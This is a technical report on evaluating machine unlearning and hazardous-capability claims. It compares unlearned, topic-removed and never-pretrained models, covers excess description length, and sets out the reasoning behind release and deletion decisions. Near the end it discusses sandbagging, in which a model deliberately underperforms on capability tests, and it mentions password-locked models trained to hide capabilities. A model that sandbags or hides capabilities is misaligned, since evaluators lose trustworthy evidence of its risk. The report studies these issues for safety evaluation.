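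| Condition of the model | Methods | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost unchanged | 3 | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but working | 5, including RMU and NPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | 3, including gradient ascent | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

The models in the first and third groups regained similarly little accuracy, but this does not show that they resisted relearning. Those in the first group had hardly lost any accuracy, while those in the third could no longer do much at all. After gradient ascent, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was around a thousand times higher than before on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

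General tests such as MMLU would also have revealed the collapsed models, and in this study their results largely matched the shift on general text. For related material, test results and the shift often differed. One method shifted the model by 17.8% on related material and 7.6% on the hazardous text, but accuracy on related questions fell by only 6.6%. The shift might be a sign of damage that the questions did not detect, or it might have no practical effect.

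Ataee and Triantafillou state that a large shift does not prove removal, because suppressing or rerouting knowledge also changes these values. On TOFU, most methods produced almost no shift, which could mean either that removing a few fine-tuned facts requires little change or that the method failed. TRIAGE can therefore rule out collapse as the reason for slow relearning, but it can't confirm that the knowledge is gone. A developer could add a simpler check by fine-tuning the unlearned and topic-removed models on an unrelated subject that is new to both. If the unlearned model is just as slow to learn that subject, its slowness on the hazardous topic is probably due to general damage.

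## Using a never-pretrained model to tell elicitation from teaching

A developer who runs a relearning test usually knows that the original model had the knowledge. Evaluators who check a new model for dangerous capabilities don't know whether it has them. If the model fails a test, then passes after an evaluator fine-tunes it on examples of the task, the fine-tuning may have elicited a capability the model already had or taught it one it lacked.

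The first score can't show whether training elicited a latent capability or taught a missing one, but the difference affects how worried the evaluator should be. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with very little data and compute, while teaching a missing one takes more information.

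### What the fine-tuning data teach on their own

The easiest check is to give a never-pretrained model, which starts from random weights, the same fine-tuning and test. Everything this model can do afterwards comes from the fine-tuning data, because it has trained on nothing else.

For some skills, the fine-tuning data alone can teach a never-pretrained model a lot. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) shows that small models with the usual language-model architecture can learn addition, multiplication and square roots from random weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretrained model gets 5% of additions right before fine-tuning and 98% after 10,000 worked sums, and that a never-pretrained model gets 95% after the same sums. The 98% then doesn't show whether the pretrained model could already add, because the sums alone are almost enough to teach addition. The evaluator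 would have to compare something else, such as how many sums each model needs to reach 90%.

Small details can change the result. In the arithmetic study, simple changes to how the sums were written significantly changed accuracy, and performance changed abruptly with the amount of training data. Using identical settings for both models can also be unfair to the never-pretrained one. A learning rate low enough to preserve a pretrained model's abilities may barely change random weights. Many fine-tuning methods also train only a small add-on and freeze everything else, which would leave the never-pretrained model's original weights random. The never-pretrained model should get whatever settings suit it best, so that its performance shows the most the data can teach.

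### Why the pretrained model nearly always wins

On most language tasks, the never-pretrained model fails after a short fine-tuning. This shows that pretraining helped the other model, but the benefit could come entirely from general language skill. A model that can already read only has to learn the topic from the fine-tuning data, while a never-pretrained model has to learn to read as well.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this head start. They trained some models on Python code from random weights, and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. They calculated how much extra Python a never-pretrained model would have needed to predict Python code as well as a pretrained one, and called this the effective data transferred. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred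 was about 1,000 times the fine-tuning data, although the pretraining text consisted of web pages, encyclopaedia articles and books.

When fine-tuning data are scarce, their results fit the formula

effective data transferred = k · D^α · N^β

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, N is the number of weights, and the other three are constants. For models pretrained on text, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Making the model ten times as large therefore multiplies the head start by 10^0.38, or about 2.4. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data divides the ratio of the head start to that data by 10^0.82, or about 6.6. So the gap between a pretrained and a never-pretrained model depends on the size of the model and the length of the fine-tuning, even if the pretraining data stay the same.

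Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mix of text and code in languages other than Python. For 300,000 characters of Python, their formulas give a head start about four times as large as the one from text alone. If the topic is programming, the text-only model is roughly a topic-removed model, though its web pages may have included some code. Comparing the two pretrained models isolates the factor of four that came from code. A comparison of either one with the never-pretrained model can't separate that factor from the much larger effect of ordinary text.

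The invented five-model table at the start of this report shows the same problem. After fine-tuning, the topic-removed model scored 16 points above the never-pretrained one. An evaluator with only that baseline might conclude that the topic-removed model had known something about the topic, although it had never trained on it. The evaluator would also attribute a 40-point advantage to the unlearned model's topic knowledge, instead of the 24 points by which it beat the topic-removed model.

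Pretraining can also hurt performance. Hernandez and colleagues found that models with about a million parameters did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones when they had more than 100 million characters of Python to train on. This is unlikely to matter when an evaluator briefly fine-tunes a large model, but it means a never-pretrained model's performance isn't guaranteed to be a lower limit.

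### Counting the bits that fine-tuning adds

Instead of comparing final scores, an evaluator can measure how much a model had to learn to reach its final score. Donoway and colleagues propose excess description length (EDL) for this:

EDL = sum of the model's losses on the n training examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example − n × final model's average loss on test examples

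The loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. On a four-choice question, a model that is guessing assigns the right answer a probability of 25%, for a loss of 2 bits. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and about 87% gives 0.2 bits.

The sum is also the length of a message. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to questions he already has, and both start with copies of the same model. Alice uses the model's predictions to give likely answers short codes and unlikely answers long ones. After each answer, they both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. At the end, Bob has the trained model, and the total length of the message is the sum of the losses. Encoding n new answers with the final model would still take n times its average loss. EDL is the difference between these two lengths, and it measures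 how much of the message went into the weights as information useful for new questions.

In the following invented example, each model trains on ten four-choice questions.

| Model (invented figures) | Loss before training on each question, in bits | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learns quickly | 2, 1, then eight of 0.2 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| Learns slowly | eight of 2, then 1 and 0.2 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 15.2 |
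| Learns nothing | ten of 2 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Already answers well | ten of 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first two models both start by guessing and perform equally well by the end. The first needed only two questions to reach that level and has an EDL of 4.6 − 10 × 0.2 = 2.6 bits, which suggests elicitation. The second was still guessing at the eighth question and has an EDL of 17.2 − 2 = 15.2 bits, which looks more like teaching.

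The last two rows show why a low EDL is not enough to identify elicitation. A never-pretrained model that learned nothing from ten questions would have an EDL of zero, and so would a model that didn't need the training. Donoway and colleagues therefore associate elicitation with an EDL that is small relative to the improvement. The first model in the table had a total EDL of only 2.6 bits, while its loss on test questions fell by 1.8 bits per question.

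A single example can have this much effect because it may show the model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all reasonable replies. A model that can add may only need an example of the kind of reply the evaluator wants.

EDL compares a model with a later version of itself, so it requires no reference model, but it doesn't show how many bits are a lot. An evaluator could get a scale by measuring the EDL of a topic-removed model on the same examples, but would have to train that model first.

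### How the bits change with more data

Donoway and colleagues also look at EDL per example as the training set grows. In elicitation it falls from the start, because the first few examples elicit most of the capability, while in teaching it can rise before it falls.

They explain the rise with a simple model. A task depends on K separate pieces of knowledge, each example supplies one of them at random, and each piece lowers the loss on questions about it by Δ bits. After n examples, the expected EDL per example is

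(K · Δ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

With 100 pieces of knowledge worth 2 bits each, this gives 0.18 bits per example for 20 examples, a peak of 0.60 for 179, and 0.20 for 1,000. After 20 examples, the model still lacks most of the pieces and fails most test questions, so its final loss is not much lower than its losses along the way. After 1,000, most of the examples have repeated something the model had already learned. An evaluator who measured EDL at only one dataset size could not tell these two situations apart.

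Learning how to format the answers can hide the pattern. Format is easy to learn, so EDL per example may fall at first even when the model is learning the skill from scratch. An evaluator with a small dataset could mistake this fall for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

They also warn that EDL depends on the training algorithm. With a lower learning rate, the losses fall more slowly and their sum is larger, so the same capability can look more like something taught. Because EDL averages over all the test questions, it gives little weight to rare skills, which could be the ones that matter for a safety evaluation. If 5% of the questions concern one laboratory technique, and learning it lowers the loss by 2 bits on each of them, the average improvement is only 0.1 bits per question.

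### The controlled experiments

*Bits That Count* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies EDL to real language models. It reports that when a model already has a capability, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance, while teaching a new capability takes orders of magnitude more information for comparable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

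Donoway and colleagues outline the experiments in a companion paper, which appears to be this one. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill that the main task required, such as multiplication written with operator signs, and then measured the main task again. This reduced the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. In another control, they shuffled the answers and EDL fell to nearly zero, which confirms that it measures something learnable in the data and not just the amount of training.

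These controls don't include a never-pretrained model. The models were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in several sizes, and TinyStories-1B, which, judging by its name, was trained on simple children's stories. Such a model may be close to one pretrained without arithmetic.

The lack of an untrained baseline does not seriously weaken the main conclusion. Teaching a skill in advance changes whether the model has that skill while leaving its general language ability about the same, which a comparison with random weights cannot do. It is like a topic-removed comparison in reverse, with the topic added instead of left out. However, the researchers taught the skill deliberately and in a tidy form. If a model learned a hazardous skill from scattered remarks on web pages, it's less clear that the pattern would be equally clean.

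### Training very few weights

Training only a small number of weights also limits what fine-tuning can teach. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by Donoway and others, measures the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of this gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if full fine-tuning raised a score from 40% to 80%, training 100 weights might be enough to reach 60%. The share of the gap recovered fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained weights increased.

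In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) brought a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion weights to 91% on the GSM8K mathematics test by training 13 numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short sentence of plain text. Instructions for solving school mathematics problems wouldn't fit in that space, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its weights.

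This reasoning doesn't require a never-pretrained model, but it has two limits. First, Morris and colleagues got their result with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times as large for the same performance. A fixed limit on the number of trained weights could therefore classify the same capability as latent under one training method and missing under another. Second, 26 bytes is enough to store a date, a temperature or the name of a reagent. Success after training only a few weights is therefore good evidence that a model already had a broad skill, but much weaker evidence that it already knew a particular fact.

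The 2025 paper presents its results only as a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching. All its percentages use the fully fine-tuned model as the reference, so they show how little training it takes to get part of the way to that model's performance, but not where the capability came from.

### What a model could already produce

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from capability creation by what a model could do before the extra training. A model's accessible support is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within limited budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and the like. Elicitation makes these behaviours more likely, while capability creation adds new ones to the set, which is close to what this report calls teaching.

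They describe training with an equation borrowed from the physics of free energy. For a given prompt, training looks for the distribution of responses q that minimises

average energy of the responses + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Responses that the training examples or rewards favour have low energy. KL measures how far q has moved from p₀, the distribution before training, and β sets how heavily the equation penalises that movement. The solution is

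q(y) = p₀(y) · e^(−energy of y / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each response by some factor.

Suppose the original model gives a correct response with probability 0.001, the correct response has an energy 1 lower than all others, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of that response by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to 96%. On a benchmark, this would look like a new capability, although the original model already produced the response about once in a thousand tries. If the original probability had been one in a trillion, the same training would have raised it to only about two in 100 million.

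Li and Liu divide behaviours into four levels. The model already produces those at the first level reliably. Those at the second are rare but turn up under repeated sampling. Those at the third depend on a long chain of unlikely steps, so reaching them takes search, tools or feedback along the way. Those at the fourth are out of reach without new information or a different learning process. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples can each be elicitation or part of creation, depending on where the candidate responses or examples come from.

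The practical test is to sample many responses from the original model and see whether any are right. It needs no reference model, but it doesn't work on four-choice questions, where guesses are often right. It can also miss knowledge in an unlearned model, because a model treated with RMU may produce only gibberish until a little fine-tuning restores its accuracy. Li and Liu's definition can cover this case because its budgets include optimisation as well as sampling. But then whether the knowledge was accessible depends on how much fine-tuning the evaluator allows.

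### Latent knowledge and the speed of learning

Sampling can also predict how fast a model learns, at least for one type of fact. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 800 medical terms and their codes in a standard catalogue. These codes, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, are very hard to guess. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of its code if at least one answer was right.

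On average, the model learned codes it had latent knowledge of after 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. The effect changed during training, but on average the model was about 2.6 times as likely to learn a given code next if it had latent knowledge of it, after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appeared in medical sources. It also learned codes faster when it had more latent knowledge of them. Codes it got right in at least 10% of the samples took one pass on average, while those it got right less often, but at least once, took 3.4.

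The 69.7% is as important as the difference in speed. The model learned most of the codes for which sampling had found no latent knowledge, so getting a fact right after fine-tuning is poor evidence that the model knew it before. However, the model may have partly known some of these codes. If it gives a code a probability of 1%, all 50 samples will miss it about 60% of the time.

In another part of the study, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a catalogue of gene functions and tested it on terms they had left out. Of 379 codes that the model had got wrong at first, it got 5.8% right at some point, and was more likely to do so for codes of which it had latent knowledge. This resembles Deeb and Roger's test, in which fine-tuning on some facts brings back others, but here nobody had suppressed the facts beforehand. The effect was small, and the count includes codes that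 the model answered correctly after only one of the 20 passes.

A never-pretrained model would be a poor baseline for this study, because it would also have to learn to read the prompts. Marosi and Antal's false-rule control would suit it better. Here, that would mean fine-tuning a second copy of the same model on wrongly matched terms and codes.

### Models with a known secret

These methods are hard to judge without knowing whether the capability was there. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, address this by training models to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. They also built a version based on circuit breaking that is harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden capability in both kinds of model, while steering, which alters a model's activations directly, did not. On a code-writing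 task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-breaking version.

Researchers could test EDL or a never-pretrained baseline by running it on a locked model and on a similar model that never had the skill, then counting how often it correctly distinguished elicitation from teaching. Good results would be encouraging but would not prove that the method works on ordinary models, because a deliberately locked capability may be easier to release than one a model only half learned in pretraining.

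### A continuum with clear ends

None of this work supplies a sharp line between elicitation and teaching. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, come closest to a general definition, and they decline to choose a cut-off. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The information a model holds about the task is then

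length of the shortest program without the model − length of the shortest program that can use the model

The program can contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the definition puts different ways of adapting a model on one scale. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes could adapt large language models to perform strongly on some tasks.

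They also tested models with random weights, which the other elicitation studies here do not report doing. For two language models and three tasks (mathematics, translation and following instructions), they compared versions with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Strong performance first became achievable after pretraining, but the best results typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs achieved the same performance.

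It is hard to say whether the pretrained models already had these capabilities, because a program of several gigabytes can teach a model a great deal, yet even long programs could not get strong performance from random weights. The extremes are easier to classify. Training thirteen parameters can't teach a model mathematics, and a never-pretrained model that learns to add must have learned it from the sums it was trained on. For cases in between, Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to decide how short a program must be, or how high a score, to count as elicitation. Li and Liu's four levels similarly depend on a budget, and in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's work, the less the model already knew, the longer it took to learn the codes.

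Their definition also in effect uses the never-pretrained model as its baseline, because random weights would hardly shorten any program. General language skill therefore counts as information about the task. For a claim about a hazardous topic, it would be more useful to measure how much longer the shortest program is with a topic-removed model than with the model under test.

However, nobody can calculate the shortest program. Researchers can only find programs that work, and each one sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Finding a short program therefore shows that the capability is easy to bring out, but an evaluator who finds only long ones can't conclude that it is hard, because somebody else may find a shorter one.

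## What each comparison lets a safety decision conclude

A developer usually measures what a model still knows to make a decision, such as whether to publish the weights, serve the model through an interface, or certify to someone that it has deleted their data. The table below applies the invented scores of the five models from the start of this report to these decisions.

| Decision | Useful comparison | False assurance | False alarm |
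| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing weights | Unlearned and topic-removed models after fine-tuning (66% and 42%) | Unlearned and original models before fine-tuning (32% and 70%) | Topic-removed and never-pretrained models after fine-tuning (42% and 26%), which makes a model that never studied the topic look knowledgeable |
| Serving through an interface | Unlearned and topic-removed models before fine-tuning (32% and 34%) | A perfect match with the document-removed model, which still scores 64% | The unlearned model's 66% after fine-tuning, if no user can fine-tune it |
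| Certifying deletion | Unlearned and document-removed models, both before fine-tuning (32% and 64%) and after (66% and 67%) | Unlearned and topic-removed models before fine-tuning (32% and 34%) | Document-removed and original models before fine-tuning (64% and 70%), which makes a correct deletion look like almost no change |

### Publishing the weights

Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, so the unlearned model's 66% matters much more than its 32%. The topic-removed model's 42% shows how much better the developer could have done by filtering the data.

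Even this test is too weak to support a decision about release. Its fine-tuning questions cover different facts from its test questions, but an attacker would train on anything relevant. Whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge or teaches it matters to the attacker only because one may take more effort than the other. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models, for example, needed little fine-tuning on the missing data to catch up. Publishing a model can therefore be a mistake even if the developer is right that it contains no knowledge of a topic.

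### Serving the model through an interface

Users who can only send prompts can't run the fine-tuning that raised the unlearned model's score from 32% to 66%. For these users, 32% is the relevant figure, provided the developer measured it with the strongest prompts it could devise and not just with plain questions. The 66% becomes relevant if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or if someone steals the weights.

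A system can withhold knowledge that its underlying model has. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic claims that Fable won't give users certain information, this is an output claim about the whole system, and the model's weights may still contain that information.

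Such claims depend on which safeguards are switched on. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

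They also depend on the date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' results were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to answering about 57%.

### Certifying deletion

To earn a deletion certificate, the unlearned model must match the document-removed model's score of 64%, so its score of 32% counts as a failure. The certificate has almost no bearing on safety, because a model can meet this target and still answer most of the hazardous questions.

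Matching scores would not be enough for a certificate, since two models can both get 64% while answering different questions correctly. The developer should compare the models' answers about the content of the deleted documents, using several retrained models to allow for chance. It should also document the procedure, which Thudi and colleagues argue is the only part outsiders can audit.

### Comparing the world with and without the release

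Developers who publish weights often rely on a comparison between two states of the world. The marginal risk of a release is

expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it does not

Marginal risk is measured against everything people can already use, such as textbooks, search engines and other models, so it can be low even when removal has failed. If the unlearned model reaches 66% after fine-tuning but a model that anyone can already download reaches 68%, releasing the unlearned model probably adds little risk. If the best available model reaches only 30%, releasing even the topic-removed model, at 42%, could add some risk.

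OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before anyone else did. They used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. They also trained it to write and run code in hacking contests.

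OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with both closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology evaluations, another open model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

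Comparing a model with o3 helps judge its absolute level of danger, but the comparison is only as reliable as OpenAI's rating of o3. Comparing it with open models helps judge marginal risk, but this requires putting equal effort into each model. If researchers fine-tune their own model for a dangerous task but test the others as downloaded, they will overstate the risk their model adds.

Judging each release by its marginal risk also lets small increases add up, which better testing can't fix. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and every developer releases only models that score at most three points above the best one available. After ten releases, open models could score 70%. A developer who relies on marginal risk should therefore also set an absolute limit.

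### Comparing people with and without the model

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers randomly assign some participants to work with the model and others to work without it, and the uplift is the difference in their success rates. Uplift is closer than a model's test score to the harm developers worry about, because participants have to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and carry out the work.

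*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in synthetic biology with possible harmful uses. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, language models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The researchers preregistered the trial, fixed their statistical plan before they knew who was in which group, and used independent adjudicators. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants, covered only short tasks, or both.

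By then, the leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can have a lot of relevant knowledge yet add little to what a novice can do in the lab. Novices may lack the manual skill, or they may not know what to ask.

The result is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Suppose that 10% of novices finish the tasks without AI and 20% finish with it (invented figures). In a trial that splits 153 people evenly, this doubling would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. The result also doesn't cover trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026.

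An ordinary uplift trial can't show how much of the help comes from hazardous knowledge. To measure that, researchers would need a third group working with a topic-removed model. If, in another invented example, 10% succeeded without AI, 25% with the topic-removed model and 30% with the full one, filtering would have prevented only 5 of the 20 percentage points of uplift.

This could easily happen, because a model can look up what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, answered questions well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Someone with a search engine could find the same abstract without the model, but the model could also explain it, combine it with other papers and help plan the work. A topic-removed comparison without tools doesn't measure any of these abilities.

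Some of the relevant skills hardly depend on having read about the topic. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, describes one example. The model received RNA sequences with numerical scores, but no explanation of what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants on both tasks. Removing hazardous papers from its training data would probably leave most of this ability in place. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test with a similar property. The model has to predict whether experiments will support a hypothesis, and its predictions are checked against 21 results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly.

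### What companies compare their models with

When a company states that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it usually compares the model with human experts, an earlier model or a written threshold, and seldom with a model trained on different data.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, while admitting that it is hard to be sure, and concludes that the model does not reach CB-2. The CB-2 conclusion compares the model with "one of a small number of world-leading specialists", so a model could fall short of that threshold and still be a great help.

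Anthropic has changed the comparison in its threshold for new weapons. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors in general. He calls the new version strictly harder to reach and therefore a weakening of the policy, and he objects that Anthropic's system card presented it as a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold among its updates. A model that saved a skilled team months of work might have crossed the old threshold and might not cross the new one. So a statement from before the change that a model is "below the threshold" can't be compared with one from after it.

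In one of several tests for the capability in Mythos 5.1, experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks using web search, research tools and a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. They rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple search) to 4 (rare insights a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. With so few experts and such different ratings, the result could depend a lot on whom Anthropic asked.

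The automated test results were less reassuring. On virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. It also passed Anthropic's 0.80 mark on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic regards the automated tests as necessary but not sufficient. It based its conclusion about CB-2 largely on weaknesses reviewers observed, such as few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported findings from the literature and badly calibrated technical detail. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can't check them as easily as a score.

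Anthropic's partner paired five biologists with language-model experts and asked each team to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the two teams with plant specialists from those of the three generalist teams. This suggests that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing expertise. The exercise did not measure uplift, because no team worked without the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it, but the exercise did not test this.

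For later models, Anthropic relied partly on comparisons with earlier ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had kept several of the disqualifying weaknesses. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly describes that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Relying on such a comparison saves work and is reasonable for one small step, but many such steps can add up to a large change, as can also happen with marginal risk.

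Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about the next model. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have counted as reaching it, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. In the system card passages he quotes, graders estimate that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time estimate is a direct, if rough, measure of what the model adds, and it nearly doubled between two models released less than two months apart. If Anthropic stated in advance how many days would count as crossing the threshold, outsiders could judge the next claim more easily.

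OpenAI, by contrast, recently rated both GPT-6.2 models as High for biology and chemistry, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported, so it does not claim that its best model lacks hazardous biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for High and for the next level, Critical, so any claim of absence concerns only Critical. SecureBio also tested a version of Astra without biological safeguards and found mixed changes compared with earlier models, but no distinct jump. This is useful evidence about what the latest model adds, but the earlier models were already highly capable.

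### When a failed search is evidence of absence

If testers look for a capability and don't find it, the model may lack it or the testers may not have looked hard enough. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a developer has to show to rule out the second explanation. In this account, a capability evaluation should produce an upper limit on how dangerous a model could be in a particular setting. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and estimates the limit from the result.

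When the danger is misuse, the testers have to be at least as capable as the people who would misuse the model. A hundred full-time contractors with good tools might well be more capable than every lone terrorist likely to try. That argument works only while conditions stay fixed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the tests as fine-tuning and prompting methods improve, and respond if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, nobody can respond, and no team of testers can match the whole research community over the coming years.

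OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss is therefore good evidence about what attackers could do in August 2025. That evidence becomes weaker as fine-tuning methods improve, because attackers can apply the new methods to weights that are still available. A developer planning to publish weights should leave a margin for this. If it considers a score of 60% dangerous, the topic-removed model in the invented table is 18 points below the limit after fine-tuning, at 42%, while the unlearned model is already above it.

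A search can also fail because the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse in a test than it could. Redwood Research considers fine-tuning a remedy if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training rewards it for doing better, but neither condition is certain. With only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model could sandbag on a single test task and never encounter anything like it in training. Training on human demonstrations may also fail to bring out a strategy that no human would use.

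According to the post, the models of its time were incapable of such targeted sandbagging. That assumption needs checking for each new model, and Anthropic reports somewhat stronger covert capabilities in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models. The helpful-only version also sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic does not think this significantly affects its conclusions, but it suspects that this version makes some of the model's weaknesses look worse than they are, so it is modestly less confident.

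Unlearning creates a similar problem even when the model isn't acting strategically. Testers who only prompted the unlearned model in the invented table would estimate its limit at 32%, which is 34 points below what anyone with the weights could reach. Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.1 relied on prompting, tools and longer working time, not on fine-tuning for weapons tasks. That seems reasonable for a model that Anthropic serves through an interface and has not described as unlearned, as long as the weights stay secure. The same tests would not be enough to decide whether to publish an unlearned model's weights.

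### A short form for reporting a claim

A claim of removal is much easier to check if the developer states the comparison and its limits in a fixed form. The limits are easy to leave out. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, gives a good example of including them in its summary of tests of Claude Opus 5.5's effect on AI research. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment.

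The form below has seven entries, filled in with the invented figures for two claims about the same unlearned model. The fine-tuning entry should give the data, the number of steps, the learning rates tried and the cost, because "resists fine-tuning" could otherwise mean that the model resists ten steps or ten thousand.

| Entry | Claim for publishing weights | Claim for a deletion request |
| --- | --- | --- |
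| Target | Knowledge of the hazardous topic | Influence of the listed documents |
| Comparison | Topic-removed model | Document-removed model |
| How the developer built it | Trained from scratch, with the filter's rules published | Trained from scratch by the original procedure without the listed documents, with the number of runs stated |
| Test | Four-choice questions, where guessing gives 25% | The same questions |
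| Permitted fine-tuning | A short run on other facts about the topic | The same run |
| Result | 66% against 42% after fine-tuning, so the claim fails | 32% against 64% before fine-tuning and 66% against 67% after it, so the claim fails |
| Not claimed | Safety when the model has search tools or documents, resistance to longer or more targeted fine-tuning, or low marginal risk | Ignorance of the topic, or silence about facts that other documents support |
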